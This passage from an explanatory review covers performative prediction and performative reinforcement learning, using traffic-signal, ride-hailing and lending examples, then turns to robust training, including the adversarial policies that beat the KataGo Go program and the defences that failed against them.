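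θ(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ) on data from D(θ(t)).

The new model is the best one for the old model's data. If the loss is smooth and curves upward around its minimum, retraining converges from any starting point when

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, β is how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss, and γ is how sharply the loss curves. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the final model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is a half, ten rounds cut the distance to at most about a thousandth of what it was. For the road forecast with squared error, β and γ are equal, so the ratio is below one if raising the forecast by one percentage point deters less than one percentage point of drivers.

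The final model is stable, because retraining on the data it induces would leave it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues show that if any one of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the response to the model changes abruptly at a threshold. In traffic terms, a road jams whenever the forecast chance of a jam is below one half, and stays clear otherwise. Retraining then alternates forever between forecasting a certain jam and forecasting no jam.

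They also simulated loan applicants, using 18,357 records from a public credit-scoring dataset. Applicants could change three of ten features, such as the number of credit lines they had open, and shifted each one in proportion to its weight in the model. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could change these features only a little, but failed to settle when they could change them a lot. A gentler method, which adjusts the model slightly each round instead of refitting it completely, also settled when applicants could change little. None of the tested settings met the condition that guarantees this, so the condition seems stricter than necessary.

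*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a 2025 survey, notes that this theory assumes people respond smoothly to changes in the controller, whereas strategic classification models their goals. This helps designers because they don't need to know why people react. But some gaming isn't smooth. A small change in the surge formula could make drivers at an airport start or stop logging off together.

### Settling on the wrong model

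Even when retraining settles, the result may not be the best available. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, which can stand for a borrower who may default. Let x be 1 for applicants who look risky and −1 for those who look safe. The model predicts a default with probability 1/2 + tx, where t is the number it learns. The true probability is

1/2 + mx + etx.

The m term is the real difference between the groups. The e term is the effect of the prediction itself. For instance, the bank charges higher interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default.

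Take m = 0.2 and e = 0.25. A model trained before anyone used predictions has t = 0.2. Once the bank uses it, the true slope becomes 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.25, so retraining sets t to 0.25, then 0.2625, and it settles at

t = m/(1 − e) = 0.27.

This stable model is accurate. It gives risky applicants a 77 percent chance of default, and 77 percent of them default. But the average squared error for any t, counting the effect of the prediction, is

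1/4 − 2mt + (1 − 2e)t²,

which is lowest at t = m/(1 − 2e) = 0.40. The error there is 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable model.

The better-scoring model exaggerates, giving risky applicants a 90 percent chance of default when 80 percent of them default. The exaggeration pushes outcomes towards the extremes, where they are easier to predict, and this lowers the error by more than the inaccuracy raises it. Such a model is performatively optimal, meaning that it has the lowest error once people's responses to it are counted. That is only the error the designer chose to measure, and here the bank would reduce it by making more of its risky customers default.

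The gap widens as predictions become more influential. In the example, e must be below 0.3 when m is 0.2, or the probability of default could exceed 1.

| Influence of the prediction (e) | Stable t | Error | Optimal t | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.210 | 0.20 | 0.210 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.201 | 0.25 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.33 | 0.183 |
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.179 | 0.40 | 0.170 |
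| 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.171 | 0.48 | 0.155 |

Traffic forecasts usually have the opposite effect, since drivers avoid roads that an app predicts will be busy. This makes e negative. With e = −0.25, the stable and optimal values of t are 0.16 and 0.13, and the errors differ by only 0.001. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is how fast the loss can change with the data. Retraining is therefore nearly optimal when people barely respond.

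Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower the error. Learning means fitting the current data better, and steering means moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected under such a model never give a reason to replace it. In the example, a bank using t = 0.27 could collect a million more records and 0.27 would still fit them best. It would find the lower error only by deploying a different model.

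### Controllers that act over time

A traffic signal's choices affect what it faces next, so its effect on people can be more complicated than a forecast's. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theory to such controllers. When people adapt to a policy, both the rewards and the way one situation leads to the next can change. Write V(π′ | π) for the total reward from running policy π′ in the conditions that arise after people have adapted to π. Rewards further in the future count for less. A policy π is stable if

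V(π | π) ≥ V(π′ | π) for every π′,

and performatively optimal if

V(π | π) ≥ V(π′ | π′) for every π′.

A stable policy is the best one for the conditions it creates. An optimal policy creates the best combination of conditions and policy.

The paper's smallest example has one situation and two actions, A and B. If the controller uses A a fraction s of the time, the reward is 0.5 − 0.2s for A and 0.5 + 0.2s for B. (The paper allows any number below a quarter in place of 0.2.) The average reward is highest, at 0.525, when the controller uses A a quarter of the time, which gives rewards of 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B. But because B's reward is higher, retraining drops A altogether. Both actions then have a reward of 0.5, and the policy is stable.

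Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if people's response is smooth and the controller pays a penalty for concentrating on a few situations and actions. The penalty's strength, λ, must exceed

12 S^1.5 (2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − δ)⁴,

where S is the number of possible situations, ε_r and ε_p measure how strongly rewards and movements between situations respond to the policy, and δ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later. With just 10 situations, δ = 0.9 and both responses at 0.01, λ would have to be about 2 million. If each reward is at most 1, the total reward could never exceed 10, so a penalty of that size would drown out the controller's purpose.

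In simulation, a much smaller penalty was sometimes enough. One player steered a shared piece across a grid towards a goal, and its partners could give up some reward to override its moves. The player retrained after each round of responses. With a penalty of λ = 1, retraining settled when the partners' behaviour shifted smoothly with the player's policy, but did not settle when they switched almost completely to their best response. Larger penalties made it settle faster. The partners were programs following a formula, so the experiment doesn't show which way real people would respond.

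Retraining from real data is also limited because the controller gets data only on situations and actions that its current policy reaches. A signal that never gives a side street a long green provides no data on how many drivers would use the street if it did. The proof for limited data therefore assumes that the deployed policy sometimes does what the best new policy would do.

These results also require a table listing every situation, which is impractical for a junction with eight lanes whose queues vary in length. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) proves similar convergence for larger problems, provided that the rewards and the changes from one situation to the next are linear in a limited set of features.

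### When people respond gradually

The basic theory assumes that people adapt fully to each model before the next one arrives, and that they always respond to a given model in the same way. Researchers have since relaxed both assumptions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a version of the theory in which behaviour also depends on earlier models, and retraining still settles if people's sensitivity meets a broader condition.

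Retraining can be easier when people respond gradually. On the road where 1.1 − 1.2f of drivers turn up, if drivers move only a third of the way towards that share each day, a share that starts at 45 percent goes to 48.7, then 49.6, and quickly settles at 50. Travellers in the Denver simulation updated their expected trip costs at the same one-third rate. When the drivers on this road adjusted fully between forecasts, they caused growing swings. A city that retimes its signals every three to five years gives drivers time to adjust fully, so it could cause these swings.

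How often a rule is updated also matters when the rule is difficult to change. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that updating after every new piece of data works well if people respond weakly to the rule, but that collecting more data between updates converges faster if they respond strongly.

### Searching for the optimal policy

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim directly for the optimal policy. Their method changes the current policy slightly in a random direction, then equally in the opposite direction, and measures the reward under the conditions each change creates. After trying many directions, it moves the policy towards those that raised the reward. These measurements include people's responses, so the method can find improvements that retraining misses, such as using action A a quarter of the time.

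Chen and Huang prove that this method reaches the optimal policy under several assumptions. People's response must be smooth, every situation must come up reasonably often under any policy, and a bonus for varying its actions must outweigh the effect of people's response. In their simulation, the method ended with a higher reward than repeated retraining, whether or not they counted the bonus.

The drawback is the number of trials, which grows roughly with the fourth power of the precision, so halving the acceptable error takes about 16 times as many. In a simulator, trials take only computing time. On real roads, each trial means changing the signals and waiting for drivers to adjust, and a thousand trials of one week each would take 19 years. Some of the trial policies would also make traffic worse.

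### Stability without smooth responses

Most of these guarantees fail if drivers respond abruptly, as they may when they coordinate. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) examines what a controller can still achieve if it chooses at random among several policies. The controller draws a policy at the start of each period, and people respond to that policy. In each situation, the learning method gradually gives more weight to actions that have earned high rewards.

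The results depend on how strict the test of stability is. A mixture of policies is globally stable if no single alternative policy would do better on average in the conditions the mixture creates. Local stability weights possible improvements only by how often the current policies reach each situation, so it gives little weight to an alternative that does better mainly in situations they rarely reach.

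Mandal proves that the method approaches local stability however abruptly people respond. After T rounds the remaining gap is roughly

√(S ln A / T)/(1 − δ)²,

where A is the number of actions. With 10 situations, two actions and δ = 0.9, and leaving out a constant, it takes about 69,000 rounds to bring the gap down to 1, a tenth of the largest possible total reward. If people needed a day to respond to each policy, this would take 190 years.

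Global stability can be impossible. Mandal constructs a chain of situations that gives no reward along the way and ends in either a situation that gives reward forever or one that never does. In this example, a mixture can be perfectly stable locally, but every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount.

If people's responses can change the movements between situations by at most ε_p, the controller can get close to global stability, but a gap remains however long it trains. With ε_p = 0.01 and δ = 0.9, and leaving out constants, the proven limits on that gap are 0.09 and 9, out of a maximum reward of 10. That range is too wide to be much use to an engineer. The local result applies more widely, and it extends to several controllers learning at once, as when each junction has its own learning signal.

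### Learning from what followers do

Tolls and charging prices have far fewer numbers to adjust than a signal policy, so trial and error is more practical. In *No-Regret Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Application to Electric Ride-Hailing*, Maddux, Maljkovic and colleagues (2025) study a leader-follower game in which an authority sets prices for charging electric cars, and ride-hailing companies respond by deciding how many cars to send to each district. The authority doesn't know the companies' profits, only how far the resulting spread of cars is from the one it wants.

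After each round, the method fits a statistical model that estimates the authority's cost at every possible price and the uncertainty of each estimate. It then tries the price with the lowest plausible cost, which may be one with a low estimated cost or one whose estimate is very uncertain. Regret is the total extra cost compared with having used the best price from the start. A method is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

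The simulation had three companies and two districts, a downtown and an outskirts with half the downtown's revenue. The authority wanted the cars split evenly between the districts. Setting prices in proportion to revenue gave a loss of about 0.22 on the authority's objective. Within 25 rounds, the first five of which used random prices, the method found prices that cut the loss to 0.00006, charging about 1.9 in the outskirts and nearly the maximum of 5 downtown. The average loss over all 25 rounds was about 0.06 above the best possible. When the companies stopped adjusting well before they reached equilibrium, the lowest loss was still only 0.0013.

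The proof assumes that similar prices lead to similar costs, that each price has only one equilibrium, and that the companies get close to it before the price changes again. A real market with three large companies may not meet these assumptions.

Road tolls are also hard to set because a small change can have no effect where a larger one would help. *Zeroth-Order Stackelberg Control in Combinatorial Congestion Games* (Masiha, Elahi and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two roads. One takes an hour if everyone uses it, and proportionally less if fewer people do. The other always takes h hours, which the authority can change. If h is below 1, drivers spread out until both roads take h hours, so shortening the second road helps everyone. If h is above 1, nobody uses the second road and every trip takes an hour. An authority that cuts the second road's time from 72 minutes to 66 sees no benefit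 and might conclude that the road doesn't matter, even though a cut to 48 minutes would have saved everyone 12 minutes.

Masiha and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of a change by comparing two nearby settings, as Chen and Huang do, instead of calculating a slope that may not exist. They prove that the method reaches a point where small changes give no clear improvement. Such a point may not be the best setting, and an authority stuck at 72 minutes would be at one.

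They tested the method on parts of the Winnipeg, Chicago and Philadelphia road networks, dividing a fixed amount of extra capacity among the roads. On Winnipeg, it was as accurate as an earlier method and about 23 times faster. On the Philadelphia problem, the earlier method completed no more than five updates in ten hours. But each comparison used a computed equilibrium, with every road's travel-time formula known. The tests show that the search is fast when a good model of drivers already exists, but not how well it would work with measurements from real drivers.

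### Improvements that disappear

Engineers retraining a controller usually have several candidate updates and can seldom deploy them all, so they test the candidates on past data or in a simulator and pick the winner. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, measured how often this method fails when other players adapt to the new policy. They studied 30 decisions in each of three settings: two simplified poker games and a collection of multi-player computer games. In 51 of the 90 decisions, none of the top-scoring updates in the test before deployment was among the best afterward.

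In one set of poker tests, updates were much more likely to backfire when opponents had longer to adapt. Of the updates that had looked like improvements, 2.5 percent made things worse after opponents adapted for one step, and 51.7 percent did after eight steps. An engineer who checked only the first step would have approved updates that were about as likely to do harm as good.

A simulator can be accurate overall and still be a misleading test. Suppose it scores 100 policies perfectly, except that it swaps the scores of two policies ranked next to each other. Its average error is tiny, but if training keeps proposing to replace the better of those two with the worse, the change will pass the test every time. Training tends to find policies that score well, so it may well find the ones that the simulator scores too highly.

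Wang and colleagues suggest spending a limited number of realistic tests on the candidate updates whose results could change the decision. In a driving simulator with eight candidates, the average loss from picking the wrong one was 0.0435 when the tests were spread evenly and 0.0055 with this method. The method helped substantially in one poker game but only slightly in the other, and the results for the multi-player games were inconclusive. All the opponents were programs, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a new fare rule or signal plan would backfire.

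### Who leads when both sides learn?

Faster retraining can also change who moves first. Zrnic and colleagues observed that the side that adapts more slowly becomes the leader, and found that both sides can be better off when the people lead and the model follows.

The lender from the previous section, which wants to lend to everyone with an honest score of at least 50, shows why. If it moves first, it sets the cutoff at 70, and an applicant with an honest score of 55 spends $75, or $5 a point, to reach it. Suppose instead that the lender can retrain almost at once. If all the applicants raise their scores by 10 points, the lender moves the cutoff from 50 to 60 and lends to the same people as before, so each applicant has spent $50 for nothing. Applicants who expect this leave their scores alone, and the cutoff stays at 50.

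This works only if the applicants act as a group. One person with an honest score of 45 barely affects the cutoff and would still gain by spending $25 to reach 50. The lender must also learn quickly who deserved a loan, but repayment records take months to build. Fares are easier to update, since an app can count cars and requests by the minute.

### Followers who mislead now to gain later

A controller that learns from people's responses gives them a reason to respond misleadingly. Suppose an authority offers a discount to get ride-hailing cars to charge in the outskirts, and raises it by $1 each week until the cars come. The detour costs a company $2 per car. A company that considers only the current week sends its cars when the discount reaches $3, and gains $1 a car every week. A patient company waits two more weeks until the discount reaches $5, then gains $3 a car every week. By the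 end of that first $5 week, both companies have gained $3 a car in total, and the patient company is ahead from then on. The authority pays it $2 a car more each week than it needed to, and would wrongly infer from its data that the detour costs more than $4.

Maddux and colleagues' method assumes that companies respond only to the current price, which rules out this kind of behaviour. Three large companies would be well placed to hold out, since each has a visible effect on the result. A single driver who misled the system would lose money and barely change a price that depends on thousands of people. Groups can hold out, though. The couriers in #DeclineNow turned down low-paying orders in the hope of better offers later, although as far as they knew, the rule they faced was fixed.

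One defence is to learn more slowly. If the authority changed the discount once a year, a company would have to give up two years of gains to reach $5, and would only break even after three. Few managers would wait that long. But slow learning also leaves a bad price in place for longer and gives people more time to study the rule. For signals that rely on vehicles' messages, Qu and colleagues recommended frequent updates to reduce that time. Whether people are more likely to do harm by exploiting the current rule or by misleading the system that updates it depends on whether the controller faces thousands of separate drivers or a few organised fleets.

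## Does training against the worst case help?

Retraining reacts to what people have already done. Robust training prepares a controller in advance by choosing the policy whose worst result over a stated set of conditions is best. The conditions might be traffic patterns, sensor faults or ways in which drivers could respond. If J_k(θ) is the expected total reward of a policy with parameters θ under condition k, robust training looks for

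max over θ of [min over k of J_k(θ)].

The inner step finds the condition in which a policy does worst, and the outer step picks the policy whose worst result is best. Training on varied conditions instead maximises the average of the J_k, so it can favour a policy that fails badly in one condition but does well enough in the others. When there are too many conditions to check, designers can train an opponent to search for the worst ones while the controller learns to cope with them.

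### How wide should the set be?

Suppose a city is choosing between three signal plans. The table shows the average delay in seconds under each.

| Plan | Ordinary day | Drivers reroute | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 80 | 200 |
| B | 45 | 55 | 130 |
| C | 70 | 75 | 90 |

A city that considers only ordinary days picks A, and the delay doubles once drivers reroute. If the city also trains against rerouting, robust training picks B, whose worst delay across those two conditions is 55 seconds. If it adds sabotage, robust training picks C, and everyone waits 25 seconds longer on ordinary days than under B. Training for the average of the three conditions would narrowly pick B.

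The max-min rule ignores how likely each condition is. If every day is either ordinary or sabotaged, C's average delay is lower than B's only when sabotage happens on more than about 38 percent of days.

### Most drivers are not worst-case opponents

A saboteur looks for whatever change adds the most delay, but commuters make only changes that shorten their own trips, and many harmful changes don't. If a signal relies on reported vehicle counts, a saboteur might invent cars on any road, but a driver on the main road gains only by making the main road look busier. Training a controller against every possible false report therefore covers many that no self-interested driver would send. Self-interested drivers can still do a lot of harm, as the simulation of colluding vehicles in Monaco showed.

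Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, measured how much accuracy programs lose when they are trained to expect the worst from an attacker. They trained programs to recognise ten kinds of animals and vehicles in pictures, while an attacker made small changes to the pictures to cause mistakes. One type of attacker benefited from any mistake, and another only when the program mistook an animal for a vehicle or the reverse. The table shows the percentage of pictures that each program got right.

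| Training | No attack | Attacker who wants animal-vehicle mistakes | Attacker who wants any mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against animal-vehicle mistakes | 85.1 | 73.4 | 33.4 |
| Against any mistake | 79.8 | 67.4 | 45.5 |

Training the classifier to resist any mistake an attacker might cause lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures by 13 points. Training it against the attacker's specific goal recovered about 5 of those points and protected it better against that attacker, but worse against one with other aims. When the attacker wanted confusions within a category, such as a dog for a cat, training for that goal improved accuracy against the attacker by only 3 points and didn't improve it on unaltered pictures.

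The worst case is still the right model for saboteurs and for contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It also makes sense when designers can't tell what people want, or when a failure would be far worse than somewhat slower service on ordinary days.

### Signals that meet unfamiliar traffic

Kwesiga and colleagues trained one signal on three patterns of origins and destinations and another on a single pattern. The signal trained on three patterns handled unfamiliar traffic better. On the most unfamiliar pattern, the single-pattern signal delayed eastbound traffic more than a conventional signal they had tuned for that pattern.

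That test was easier for the signal with varied training. On the researchers' scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the test pattern differed by 0.60 from the only pattern the other signal had trained on, but by only 0.35 from one of the three that this signal had trained on. The two performed similarly on a test pattern that was about equally close to both signals' training. Varied training had only small drawbacks. The signal with three patterns needed about 1,250 simulated hours to level off instead of 500, but did about as well as the other on the pattern they had both trained on. Vehicles in two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour waited slightly longer than they did under the conventional signal, because the reward adds up everyone's delay and quiet streams contribute little to the total.

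Changing the amount of traffic is a milder test than changing its pattern. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* reports that with 15 percent less traffic than in training, a learned signal had an average delay of 26 seconds, compared with 36 for a vehicle-actuated signal and 43 for a fixed plan.

Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, trained signals against an opponent in a simulated grid of nine junctions, spaced as in central Athens. Every ten minutes, the opponent observed the speed and density of traffic at each junction and chose a mixture of eight demand patterns. Its reward rose with the time that vehicles spent waiting. The longest average queue under any pattern was 51 vehicles with these signals, compared with 105 with ordinary signals trained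 on a single, evenly spread pattern. Under a pattern that neither version had met in training, the queue was 38 vehicles instead of 66. Because the ordinary signals had trained on only one pattern, the gain might come from the variety of patterns alone, not from the opponent's choices.

In the follow-up, *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control*, Pei, Borger and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by training the ordinary signals on all eleven of their demand patterns in turn. The robust signals started from these and trained further against an opponent that kept learning. The researchers tested four learning methods on a grid of 25 junctions and on a network of 30 junctions in Monaco. The longest average queue fell by 18 to 87 percent on the grid and by 3 to 74 percent in Monaco.

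The average queue across the patterns also fell, by 4 to 83 percent. This is suspicious, because ordinary training aims to minimize that average, and signals that had fully learned to do so would be hard to beat on it. The ordinary signals had probably not finished learning. The robust signals had more than twice as much training in total, and Pei and colleagues leave a test of longer ordinary training to future work.

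Sharing information between signals may help as much as worst-case training. In Monaco, one of the four methods let each signal use its neighbours' recent choices. After ordinary training, its longest average queue was 49 vehicles, compared with 55 to 81 for the other three methods after worst-case training.

The opponent could only mix patterns that the researchers had supplied, so no entry road could receive more traffic than in the busiest of them. The simulations also left out drivers' responses to the signals, although Pei and colleagues expect better signals to attract more drivers and change the routes they take.

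### Faulty sensors and false data

Training with simulated faults works well for ordinary breakdowns. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019), signals trained only with working sensors became very unreliable when some sensors failed. Signals trained with failures still clearly beat fixed-time and vehicle-actuated signals, even though those had perfect data. Li and colleagues, who repair the data and leave the controller unchanged, also tested their method on an hour of real roadside measurements with half the detector channels switched off. They consider the result good enough for a prototype.

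Unlike an ordinary sensor fault, an adversary can time false readings to do the most damage. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) pitted wind-farm controllers against opponents that falsified sensor readings. One controller excelled when the readings were accurate, but against four of the opponents the farm produced barely more power than it would have without steering its turbines. Training against an opponent does not guarantee a robust policy, since in one of the three training methods the opponent ended up dominating the controller.

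False data can also spoil retraining. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) assumes that an adversary can replace a share ε of the training data with arbitrary values. For the estimates that false values could distort most, its method finds the median, keeps the share 1 − ε of values closest to it, and averages those. Suppose nine cars each waited about 20 seconds, and one false report gives a wait of 500 seconds. The plain average of the ten values is about 68 seconds, but dropping the value farthest from the median brings it down to about 20.

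They prove that repeated retraining then gets close to a stable policy, with an error that grows with √ε, so cutting the share of false data to a quarter halves this part of the error. They also ran a simulation on an eight-by-eight grid in which 1 percent of the data was false. With plain averaging, the policy swung more widely as the false values became more extreme, while the trimmed version was almost unaffected. Raising the share of false data harmed both.

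The proof requires false data to make up less than half of every batch, and a few colluders could supply more than that on a quiet street. The method also needs a rough estimate of how much of the data is false. Trimming would not help against Uber drivers who log off together, because the app's record that they are offline is accurate.

### When the forecast of people's response is wrong

Training that anticipates how people will respond depends on a forecast, and the forecast may be wrong. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, therefore look for the model that does best under the worst response near the forecast. If D(θ) is the data that designers expect people to produce under model θ, they choose

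the θ with the smallest worst-case average loss ℓ(z; θ), over all possible data distributions within a distance ρ of D(θ).

One of their examples is equivalent to setting a price. Suppose a ride-hailing company expects 10 − p thousand riders an hour at a fare of p dollars. The best fare is $5, which brings in $25,000 an hour. If there could be up to 2,000 fewer riders than expected at any fare, the robust choice is $4, which maximizes worst-case revenue. It brings in $24,000 if the forecast is right and $16,000 in the worst case. A $5 fare would bring in $15,000 in that worst case. If the company prepares for a shortfall of up to 6,000 riders, it charges $2 and earns $16,000 an hour when the forecast is right.

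Xue and Sun found the same trade-off in simulations of loan applicants who alter their records. When the forecast of the applicants' response was exact, the ordinary optimal model did better. The further the response could stray from the forecast, the more a robust model could reduce the worst loss. In another simulation, robust training narrowed the performance gap between a majority and a minority group but raised the average loss. Xue and Sun suggest choosing ρ by comparing several values on a small sample of real responses. If the true response lies within the set, the extra loss compared with the best possible model is at most about √ρ times the standard deviation of the loss.

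Their measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to each outcome. It suits gaming poorly because if a trick has zero probability under the forecast, every distribution that includes it is infinitely far away, and no value of ρ protects against it. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) uses a measure based on how far the data would have to move, so its set can include new behaviour close to behaviour already in the data. The paper proves that repeated retraining with this set converges to a robust kind of stable model, and limits how much worse that model can be than the optimal one.

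### What happened in Go

The board game Go is the best-studied case of people exploiting a learned policy. By 2022, Go programs had been far stronger than any human for years. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, published that year, described an opponent trained to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. Training the opponent took less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, but it lost to amateur players. Human experts could copy its strategy and consistently beat many superhuman programs.

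KataGo's developer added positions based on the attack to its training, and the updated program defended well against the original opponent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new opponents against it (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). They also tried a stronger defence, with nine rounds in which KataGo and an opponent took turns learning to beat each other. In the table, search is the number of simulated continuations that KataGo explores before each move. KataGo needs about 64 to play better than any human.

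| Defence | Computing used to train the new opponent, relative to the defended program | Search | Games the new opponent won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions from earlier attacks | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training | under 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |

A third defence, which used a different type of neural network, also failed. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the original one, and people could easily have countered them. The defended programs had learned to counter particular attacks but still had the underlying weakness.

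Tseng and colleagues say Go should have been an easy case for defence, because the program was much stronger than its opponents, the opponents had few legal moves to choose from, and playing robustly doesn't conflict with playing well. They think defences need more varied training and must carry over better to new attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that language models trained against learning attackers resisted unfamiliar attacks better, although the attackers tended to settle on a narrow range of strategies.

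Finding an exploit is harder for drivers than it was for the Go researchers, who could play as many games against a frozen copy of the program as their computing resources allowed, while a commuter gets only a couple of tries a day. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the Go research, notes that the defences at least made new attacks harder to find. Unless someone shares a trick, that added difficulty might deter a commuter who would save only a few seconds, but not a saboteur with a good simulation of the signal.
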